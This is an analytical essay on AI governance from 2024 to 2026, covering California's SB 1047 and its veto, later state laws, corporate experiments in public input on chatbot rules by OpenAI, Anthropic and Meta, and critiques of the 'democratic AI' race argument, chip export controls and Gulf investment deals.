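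In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented its advice as support for making powerful models available to small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals. The report itself relied more on the lack of evidence of added risk. NTIA was prepared to recommend restrictions if it found strong evidence, despite the benefits of openness. Wider access was still a supporting reason, because thin evidence of danger might have been enough to justify restrictions if open models had benefited nobody. NTIA was probably sincere about wider access, since it reported the doubts about competition as well as the benefits.

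### SB 1047 and the campaign against it

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophic harm, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. Its sponsors included the action fund of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the EU's, and no Llama model then available reached it.

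Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, test it before release and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that couldn't afford their own machines.

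Opponents attacked the bill largely in the name of smaller developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it favoured closed models and would handicap "entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech". The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, said the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill could concentrate the technology, even though its public cluster resembled the national research cloud she had campaigned for in 2020. More than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator signed a letter saying the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

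The opponents had interests in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz said it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, and Meta was then the most prominent publisher of large open models. But Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). If the bill had clearly protected closed developers from open competition, OpenAI would probably have liked it more. Its opposition is only weak evidence against the opponents' claim, though, because OpenAI would have had to pay for compliance either way.

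Some of their objections were justified, and the bill changed a good deal in response.

| Objection | Earlier version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| More and more models would fall under the bill | Also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 calculations | Only models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million |
| Start-ups that fine-tune large models would become liable | Covered fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 calculations, whatever it cost | The fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
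| Downloaded models would need a "kill switch" | Shutdown could reach copies on a cloud company's computers | Developers need only be able to shut down copies they control |
| Managers could face criminal charges over risk forecasts | Certification under penalty of perjury | A signed statement of compliance |
| A new agency would have too much power | A Frontier Model Division set the thresholds | A nine-member board, one from the open-source community, must approve them |

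Some of the campaign's criticisms no longer matched the bill. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in August that any modification of a covered model would make a person subject to the law. By then the bill's duties fell on people who had trained a covered model or done a very large amount of fine-tuning, so a start-up that lightly adapted one would not have had to write a safety plan. Complaints about a "kill switch" also continued after the provision that prompted them was gone. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June, the open-source community could "rest easy" about the models it downloaded.

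A more serious objection survived the amendments. A published model's original developer would still have had to guard against what other people's modified versions might do, even though anyone can remove the model's safeguards. The same committee doubted that a developer could do this. It noted that a developer would be responsible for copies that others had retrained with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after about 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of words. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. On those numbers, retraining on one 65-millionth of the original amount of data can be enough to alter a model.

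Wiener softened this duty too, requiring developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". He also wrote part of the marginal-risk test into the bill by not holding developers responsible for information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. Read literally, the final definition left out copies that had cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, perhaps by mistake. But developers still had to explain how their tests allowed for later modification.

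Understanding AI argued that a cautious lawyer might therefore have told Meta not to publish a model above the threshold. It was also unclear whether a company could defend itself by showing that its model had prevented more attacks than it had enabled. As a result, the strongest models would probably all be closed while weaker ones stayed open. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, accepted this but said that if the law stopped companies from releasing such models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". The two sides disagree about how dangerous the models are. A rule that keeps them closed is justified if they could help to kill thousands of people, but if they are ordinary tools that criminals sometimes misuse, it hands the market to closed developers for little gain.

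Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it applied to models based only on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in sensitive settings. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom wanted rules based on evidence, but agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

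Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open source. Less than two weeks earlier, he had talked at a conference about a possible chilling effect on the open-source community, so the campaign's argument had reached him. It may have influenced his decision, as may the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. But his stated objection to the size threshold points away from that argument, because the threshold kept small developers out of the bill, and rules that reached small, specialised models would have burdened the open-source community heavily. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google's Brain research team and a prominent critic of the bill, nevertheless celebrated the veto in a letter headed *A victory for innovation and open source*. The veto also ended the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, the part that would most directly have democratised development.

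### The rules in force by the end of 2026

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers whose models were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, though for published weights that would do little more than remove the official copy.

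In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. It drops SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its outside audits. SB 53 has no open-source exemption, since publishing weights counts as deploying a model, but a developer may publish any model's weights as long as it discloses how it manages the risks. The law is much closer to the monitoring NTIA recommended than to the bill Newsom vetoed.

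New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

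These state laws sort developers mainly by size, whereas the EU also considers the licence. A small group that publishes its models is exempt from most of the state duties because it is small, and Meta has the same duties as OpenAI whether or not it publishes its models. The EU's threshold is also lower than California's. Llama 3.1's largest model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train, falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's, which begin at 10^26.

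## Asking the public to help set AI's rules, 2023 to 2026

Laws like SB 53 require developers to disclose how they manage risks, but developers still decide how a chatbot describes a politician or responds to a user who wants emotional support. From 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each asked members of the public about such choices. This is democratisation in the governance sense, which requires the most of a company because it has to give up some decisions.

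### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Under OpenAI's definition of a democratic process, a broadly representative group had to exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome" by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by October.

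OpenAI said the experiments were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding" on the company. It supplied a list of questions, such as whether an assistant may give medical advice or whom an image generator should draw when a user asks for "a CEO", and teams could also write their own. It limited the grants to model behaviour because it could compare a changed model with an unchanged one, but acknowledged that a democratic process could also settle other matters, including how to distribute AI's benefits.

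OpenAI's grants for public input on AI's rules came to $1 million in 2023, the year Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company. OpenAI said that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them. That is a reasonable aim for a research programme, but the same announcement said that no single individual, company or country should dictate these decisions.

Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants, and *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported what the ten winners had learnt. Many found that people often changed their views, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single vote may not be a good guide to what the public wants. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog and other local languages because speech-recognition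 tools handled them poorly.

The most encouraging result came from a team called Collective Dialogues, which looked for policies that opposing groups could all support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But each session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them.

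OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant winners' prototypes. VentureBeat asked whether the project was more than public relations. OpenAI followed up with its own surveys, but participants no longer made decisions together.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what the public said. It was already using a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". A grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and training pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer the grader picks. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project,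 which designs ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to write another.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 people who matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After voting 30 times, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers started with 21 statements, seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

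The sample was less representative than it looks. To keep out confused answers, the researchers admitted only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They argued that this screening would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of something takes much less engagement than discussing it in the past month, so the process probably left out many people who will still live with the technology.

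The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything it judged irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements. To choose among them, the researchers used a measure that favours agreement between groups. Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares:

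- If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.
- If everyone in one group agrees but only 60% of the other does, the score is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail. In the raw data the groups had 708 and 386 members, so the second statement would fail even if the larger group were unanimous, which would bring overall agreement to about 86%. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because multiplying the groups' shares gives a sizeable minority something close to a veto. A minority too small or too scattered to form its own group lacks this protection.

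Anthropic's constitution also set the length of the public's version. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in the company's document, then added public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they also had 95 ideas. They feared that training might fail on a document very different from Anthropic's.

Requiring agreement between the groups excluded some of the most political statements, including one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues report that opinion was not very polarised and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. They may be right about how chatbots should behave, but the public constitution itself isn't evidence for this, because the agreement requirement excluded statements that divided the groups.

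Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's own. The first scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, and the second scored 72.4% and 85.2%. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful, and slightly preferred the one trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability and physical appearance. The test used questions that the given facts can't settle, to see whether a model would fall back on a stereotype. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post from October 2023, called the difference in bias clear but small.

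The model trained on the public's principles was no more partisan than the other, but its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because those principles asked for objectivity, so the model more often declined to give opinions.

### One statement, from vote to model

Participants were told that their votes would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". A statement about disability came closest to fulfilling that promise, because the idea came from the participants. None of the 21 opening statements mentioned disability, and Anthropic's own constitution opposed discrimination but did not focus on accessibility.

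| Step | What happened | Who could overrule participants |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participants wrote that AI should be "accessible for people with disabilities", and two similar statements | The Collective Intelligence Project, as moderator |
| Vote | The idea scored high enough to be included | The researchers, who chose the scoring method and cut-off |
| Merging | Three researchers combined the statements into one | The same researchers |
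| Rewording | It became an instruction to choose the "most understanding" and accessible answer | The same researchers |
| Training | A grader model applied it to pairs of answers | Anthropic, which chose the prompts and the weight of each kind of training data |
| Behaviour | The research model showed less disability bias than its twin | Anthropic, which decided whether any product would use the principle |
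| Product | Anthropic added the principle to the constitution for Claude 3 | Anthropic, which could remove it later |

The researchers used their discretion carefully, working separately before comparing results, keeping close to the original wording and publishing the data. In its post, Anthropic lists their judgement calls and admits that some may have been mistakes. For instance, it says that using the same training prompts for both models was probably wrong, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. But participants had no chance to approve the merged text or to object to what happened next.

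The last step matters most because Claude 3 was Anthropic's flagship family when it came out in March 2024. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* says that the new principle came from the public process and reduced stereotype bias. Anthropic would probably not have added it without the vote, so the participants did change a leading commercial model, but only by one principle, which Anthropic chose.

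In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. It said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not mention a public vote. Its reason for the change, unrelated to participation, was that models apply principles better in new situations when they understand the reasons for them. A long, closely argued document is also harder to assemble from statements that people approve one at a time, though Anthropic could still have asked a panel of citizens to read a draft.

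### Meta's forums

Meta held its consultations with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using Deliberative Polling, a method the lab's director, James Fishkin, developed in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. According to Democracy Technologies, organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

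In October 2023 the forum asked what principles should guide chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* lists 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Unlike Polis users, they talked to one another. The lab's full report (2024) found that people who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious than those who had, and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The gaps generally narrowed after discussion, as both groups changed their views. Participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10.

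Participants also became more positive about AI in all four countries. According to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, an increase of about 18 people. They may have learnt something, but a company selling AI would also hope for this result, which is a good reason to have a university run the event.

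Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for Meta, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, that the company was publishing the results so that other companies and governments could use them, and promised a similar forum in more countries. Meta reports that it held the promised forum in October 2024 with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed how AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user, should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and interact with users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

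Both questions presupposed that Meta would offer such agents, which left people to discuss only how it should do so. The forums were about the behaviour of chatbots and agents. Meta did not use them to decide whether to publish Llama's weights, though it was claiming at the time that publishing them had democratic benefits.

### OpenAI's second thousand

OpenAI's follow-up concerned its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In February, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes. In August, a larger write-up, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), described a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. Participants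 had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weak evidence that people approve of the Model Spec. Participants never read it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learnt from data about human preferences. The model might therefore have agreed with people quite often even if the Model Spec had said something different.

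OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and in the other, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content, deferred allowing erotica for adults, and refused to allow political content tailored to particular audiences.

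OpenAI's refusal is the best argument for letting a company overrule the public. Participants judged single answers, and a persuasive political message written for one voter may look harmless. They didn't have to consider the danger of someone producing millions of such messages, but OpenAI did. Still, this is a reason to tell people about the danger and ask them again. OpenAI admits it didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds.

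### How much power changed hands

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing exercises like these. It has levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars, that track how far a company or government has handed a decision to a democratic process. They illustrate it with rules on how AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company can still do |
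|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Write the rules alone |
| 1 | Makes recommendations | Interpret or ignore them |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect by default | Amend or veto them by a procedure it set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes binding rules | Refuse only what is infeasible, illegal or outside the process's remit |
| 4 | Makes binding rules whenever a condition that the company set beforehand arises | Choose the condition, such as the launch of a new model |
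| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Act within checks and balances it doesn't control |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at level 1 and say Anthropic's experiment arguably moved from level 0 to level 1. OpenAI's August 2025 study, which came after their paper, also fits level 1 because the company's internal review could reject anything. The Democratic Inputs grants funded prototypes and transferred no decisions. Anthropic would have reached level 2 if it had fixed in advance how it would merge, accept or reject statements, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

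A company can choose to bind itself, as Meta did when it set up an Oversight Board in an earlier dispute over who should moderate its social networks. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, which is level 4, while its broader policy advice is only level 1. The board has more power than the forums but is less representative, because Meta chose experts rather than a sample of the public. A high score on the scale doesn't guarantee a good process, so Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether people can manipulate the process, and whether the company has the legal and technical means to keep its promise.

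They come from a field with some stake in the answer. Two worked at Meta's research laboratory and one at Remesh, a company whose platform competes with Polis. But the scale places the companies' best-known efforts only one step above deciding alone.

### Consultation without power

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) accuses Anthropic of showing that public input works and then writing its 2026 constitution without it. Abiri argues that Anthropic has been open about its values, but that publishing a document doesn't authorise its writers or make them answerable to the people it affects. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. Abiri wants public institutions to hold the authority instead, perhaps with citizens drafting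 the principles.

Some of the evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. Anthropic had reported that the public constitution and its own shared roughly half their concepts, which Abiri reads as 50% divergence. But participants wrote their statements from scratch, with only seven opening examples from Anthropic's principles. They may not have thought to mention the ideas missing from the public version, so the comparison doesn't show that they rejected half of Anthropic's values. Abiri also leaves out the disability principle in Claude 3, but that principle does little to answer the main complaint, because Anthropic was free to take as little as it liked.

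Companies also choose the subject, and all of these exercises concerned how a model should behave once a company had decided to build and sell it. Huang and colleagues say that their work doesn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and warn that it could distract people from them. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the stakes are high enough to justify the process. Their examples include the safety standards a model must meet before release and the incentives that leading laboratories work under. Decisions about whether to publish weights or spend billions on computers would also meet these criteria, but the companies didn't ask participants about either.

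Ovadya and colleagues defend starting small because people and organisations have to learn how to run such processes, and a company that binds itself to a badly designed one may end up with a poor decision that it can't reverse. The 2023 experiments did turn up practical problems, such as unstable opinions and unrepresentative online panels, before anything depended on the results. The Collective Intelligence Project called the work "necessarily imperfect" in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* and hoped it would lead to many more experiments.

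Ovadya and colleagues argue against relying only on elected governments to regulate AI, since companies know more about their systems and can act faster, and some governments are undemocratic. They also argue that good processes needn't slow companies down against undemocratic rivals, and that democratic decisions about AI are an example of the values the race is supposed to protect. They would leave most choices to individual users, but point out that a user's own settings can't deal with effects on other people. These are good reasons for experimenting inside companies but weaker reasons for stopping at level 1, and the case for modest steps depends on someone taking a larger one later.

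By 2026, Meta had repeated its forum and OpenAI its survey, but the results were still only advice. Anthropic had moved to asking far more people for their opinions, surveying 51,993 Americans and pointing to interviews with 81,000 Claude users, and it described this work as a way to get public input (Anthropic, 2026). A survey of that size measures opinion much more precisely than a thousand people on Polis can, but the respondents didn't write any rules. Only 15% of them trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey, and 71% wanted the government involved. But only 20% trusted the federal government with those decisions, and 43% trusted independent experts, so the answers support outside control of the companies without settling who should exercise it.

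## The argument that democracies must lead, and the few companies it favours, 2024 to 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the public how chatbots should behave, their chief executives were also using "democratic" to describe the countries they wanted to win. On 25 July 2024 Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and open up access to it, or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power". He saw "no third option", according to Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (2024).

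OpenAI had promised in 2015 to distribute AI widely, and in 2023 it paid for experiments in letting the public decide AI's rules. Altman's article presented wide access as something that would follow if democracies won the AI race. He asked for stronger security, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and international bodies to set norms. Axios reported in *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) that he wanted both Washington and the states to act more urgently. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

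OpenAI (2025) defined "democratic AI" the following May as AI that protects and incorporates "long-standing democratic principles". Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and a free market. These are good liberal principles, but none gives anyone a vote on AI. By September, OpenAI was largely equating democracy with consumer demand. In a paper on infrastructure, under the heading "Democracy as a competitive advantage", it wrote that free societies build things "because people want or need it".

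### The case for a lead

Altman mostly asserted that democracies had to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for it at length a month earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). They differ in emphasis, but their shared argument runs roughly like this:

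1. Whoever leads in very advanced AI will gain overwhelming military and economic power.
2. Such AI would also let a dictator rule without the cooperation of human police and soldiers, so a dictatorship might never end.
3. China's government is the autocracy most able to take the lead.
4. Neither treaties nor defensive technology can be relied on to contain a rival that is ahead.
5. Democracies would use a lead better, because they answer to their citizens and could spend some of it on safety.
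6. So democracies must gain a lead and keep it.

The claim about military power depends on how fast AI could advance military technology. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better weapons lost 292 people and killed perhaps 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in weapons. Amodei adds that a small lead may grow until nobody can close it, as in the fast-takeoff argument that OpenAI's founders discussed in 2016.

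This is the most speculative part of the argument, and much of the urgency depends on it. Armies still have to build weapons, test them and learn to use them. If that takes as long as it does now, a one-year lead in software won't decide much.

The claim about repression is easier to accept, because dictators have always depended on people who might refuse an order, and machines that obey one person remove that check. Amodei describes drones that follow every citizen and surveillance that finds dissidents before they organise. But these tools would work as well for an elected president as for a general secretary. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants institutions that can correct mistakes. A perfectly obedient army would put those institutions at risk in any country, including the one he wants to win.

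Aschenbrenner argues that any treaty would be unstable because each side would fear the other breaking out and gaining an unbeatable lead within months. Amodei worries that defences against powerful AI will need equally powerful AI. Even a stable balance of power, he writes, could leave each autocracy free to repress its own people.

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, then offer the benefits of AI to other countries in return for their support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he added that members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Countries that aren't natural allies could join by meeting the same standards.

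None of the six steps mentions a company, but companies are part of the future Anthropic hopes for in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. In that future, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and "a small number of AI labs lead at the frontier", all of them in the United States. Anthropic would presumably be one of them. Anthropic asks the government to tighten chip controls, act against Chinese companies that distil American models, and promote exports of American AI, all of which would help the company commercially.

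A democratic lead doesn't have to depend on a few companies. Relying on them can be defended as realistic, since only a few could build such models in 2026 and most of the strongest were American. But a coalition could pay for public computing, as France did for BLOOM, or require companies to share their models with universities and allied governments in return for protection from foreign rivals. The argument for a lead doesn't address these alternatives, so it tends to favour whichever companies are already ahead.

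People have also drawn opposite conclusions about openness from the argument that democracies must lead. In July 2025 the White House encouraged the release of open weights. OpenAI published open weights the next month, partly so that the world would build on American models.

### What follows for chips

Restricting exports of advanced chips to China follows more directly from the argument than anything else the companies ask for, but it also assumes that computing power is the scarcest ingredient in AI and that China can't soon make enough chips of its own. Anthropic's paper estimates that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Governments can restrict chips in a way that they can't restrict ideas, because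 chips are physical and few suppliers make them.

The controls do not fully block China's access to restricted chips. Anthropic's paper describes smuggling, including a case in which prosecutors accused three people of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The rules don't prevent this because they cover sales but not remote use.

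The case for the controls depends mainly on how soon advanced AI arrives. Amodei thinks the critical period will probably fall within the next several years, while China is still behind in making chips. If he is right, the controls will restrict China when it matters most. If advanced AI takes 15 years, they will have given China a strong reason and a long time to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began.

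Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wants America to win, but has argued that selling chips abroad keeps other countries, including China, dependent on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing made the casings. Each position benefits the company behind it, since Nvidia earns money from the sales and Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors can't get chips.

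The US government has not consistently followed Amodei's position. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Dubach's May 2026 scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that export controls had loosened and that no coordinated democratic coalition had formed. Most of Aschenbrenner's technology forecasts were proving accurate, but most of his political proposals had made no progress.

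Chip controls also don't require a country to favour a few firms at home. A government could ban chip sales to China while publishing models, funding public computing and breaking up its largest technology companies.

### Democratic AI in Abu Dhabi

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Its first investors included MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. In June OpenAI's paper *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* said that Stargate would ensure that AI "is shaped by democratic principles", unlike China's autocratic version.

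OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, extended the plan abroad. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres, give citizens a customised ChatGPT and start a fund for local companies. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, and therefore in "continued US-led AI leadership". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world would have to choose between "democratic AI and autocratic" AI.

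The first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI called the partnership "rooted in democratic values" and described it as the start of a "democratically powered AI network".

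The deal is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition from two weeks earlier, which included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The announcement mentions no limit on what the Emirati government may do with AI. OpenAI's accompanying security paper covers protecting its models from theft, controlling which staff have access and reviewing new models before they run abroad. It lists three principles: keeping the technological lead, building a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. These protect OpenAI's technology much more than people in the host country. In The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, the technology policy expert Kat Duffy says that if a government doesn't protect its citizens' free expression, a company supplying it is helping to "consolidate control" with AI.

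OpenAI has a good defence of the deal as American strategy. The UAE was going to build large data centres anyway, and Chinese companies might have supplied them if American ones hadn't. The UAE's money would also help pay for computers in the United States, and ordinary Emiratis would get access to a useful service. But this defence would apply to almost any government willing to choose American suppliers, so it makes "democratic" mean little more than "American".

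No private record of OpenAI's reasons for choosing the UAE has come out, but a concern for citizens' power over AI can't explain the choice. Capital, electricity, a new market or the US government's support could explain it. The Trump administration had brokered a wider AI agreement with the Emirates that month, and had just scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to such countries. So the democratic language most likely served to legitimise the Abu Dhabi deal, though keeping the Gulf aligned with the US may have been a sincere supporting reason.

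OpenAI later came closer to admitting the difficulty in an undated statement of its principles for national security partnerships, where it accepts that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says that in those cases strategic alignment may matter but shouldn't be decisive, and that it will also consider human rights and oversight. That is a better standard than the one in the Stargate UAE announcement, and Abu Dhabi would be an obvious place to apply it.

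Countries outside the leading group have their own reason to doubt the bargain. Anton Leicht, who studies such countries, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that by default they would bear all of AI's risks and get few of its benefits. He advises them to secure a stake in the supply chain. Hosting a data centre run by OpenAI gives them some stake, but the company can still withdraw its models.

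### Amodei's note to staff

In July 2025 *Wired* obtained a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He said he wasn't thrilled about the decision, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an ethical reversal.

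The note is more revealing than most public statements because Amodei wrote it for colleagues. He said that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He distinguished taking the money from handing over the means to build AI, and still opposed large training clusters in the region. He wanted investors to have a financial stake but no control, though he recognised that hoping for their money in later rounds could give them influence anyway.

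The concern about autocracies existed in private too, which counts in Amodei's favour, but Anthropic still took the money. The Qatar Investment Authority joined a funding round that September, and MGX joined another in February 2026. Opposition to autocracy was a supporting reason that shaped the terms Anthropic wanted, but Anthropic accepted the investment because it needed capital.

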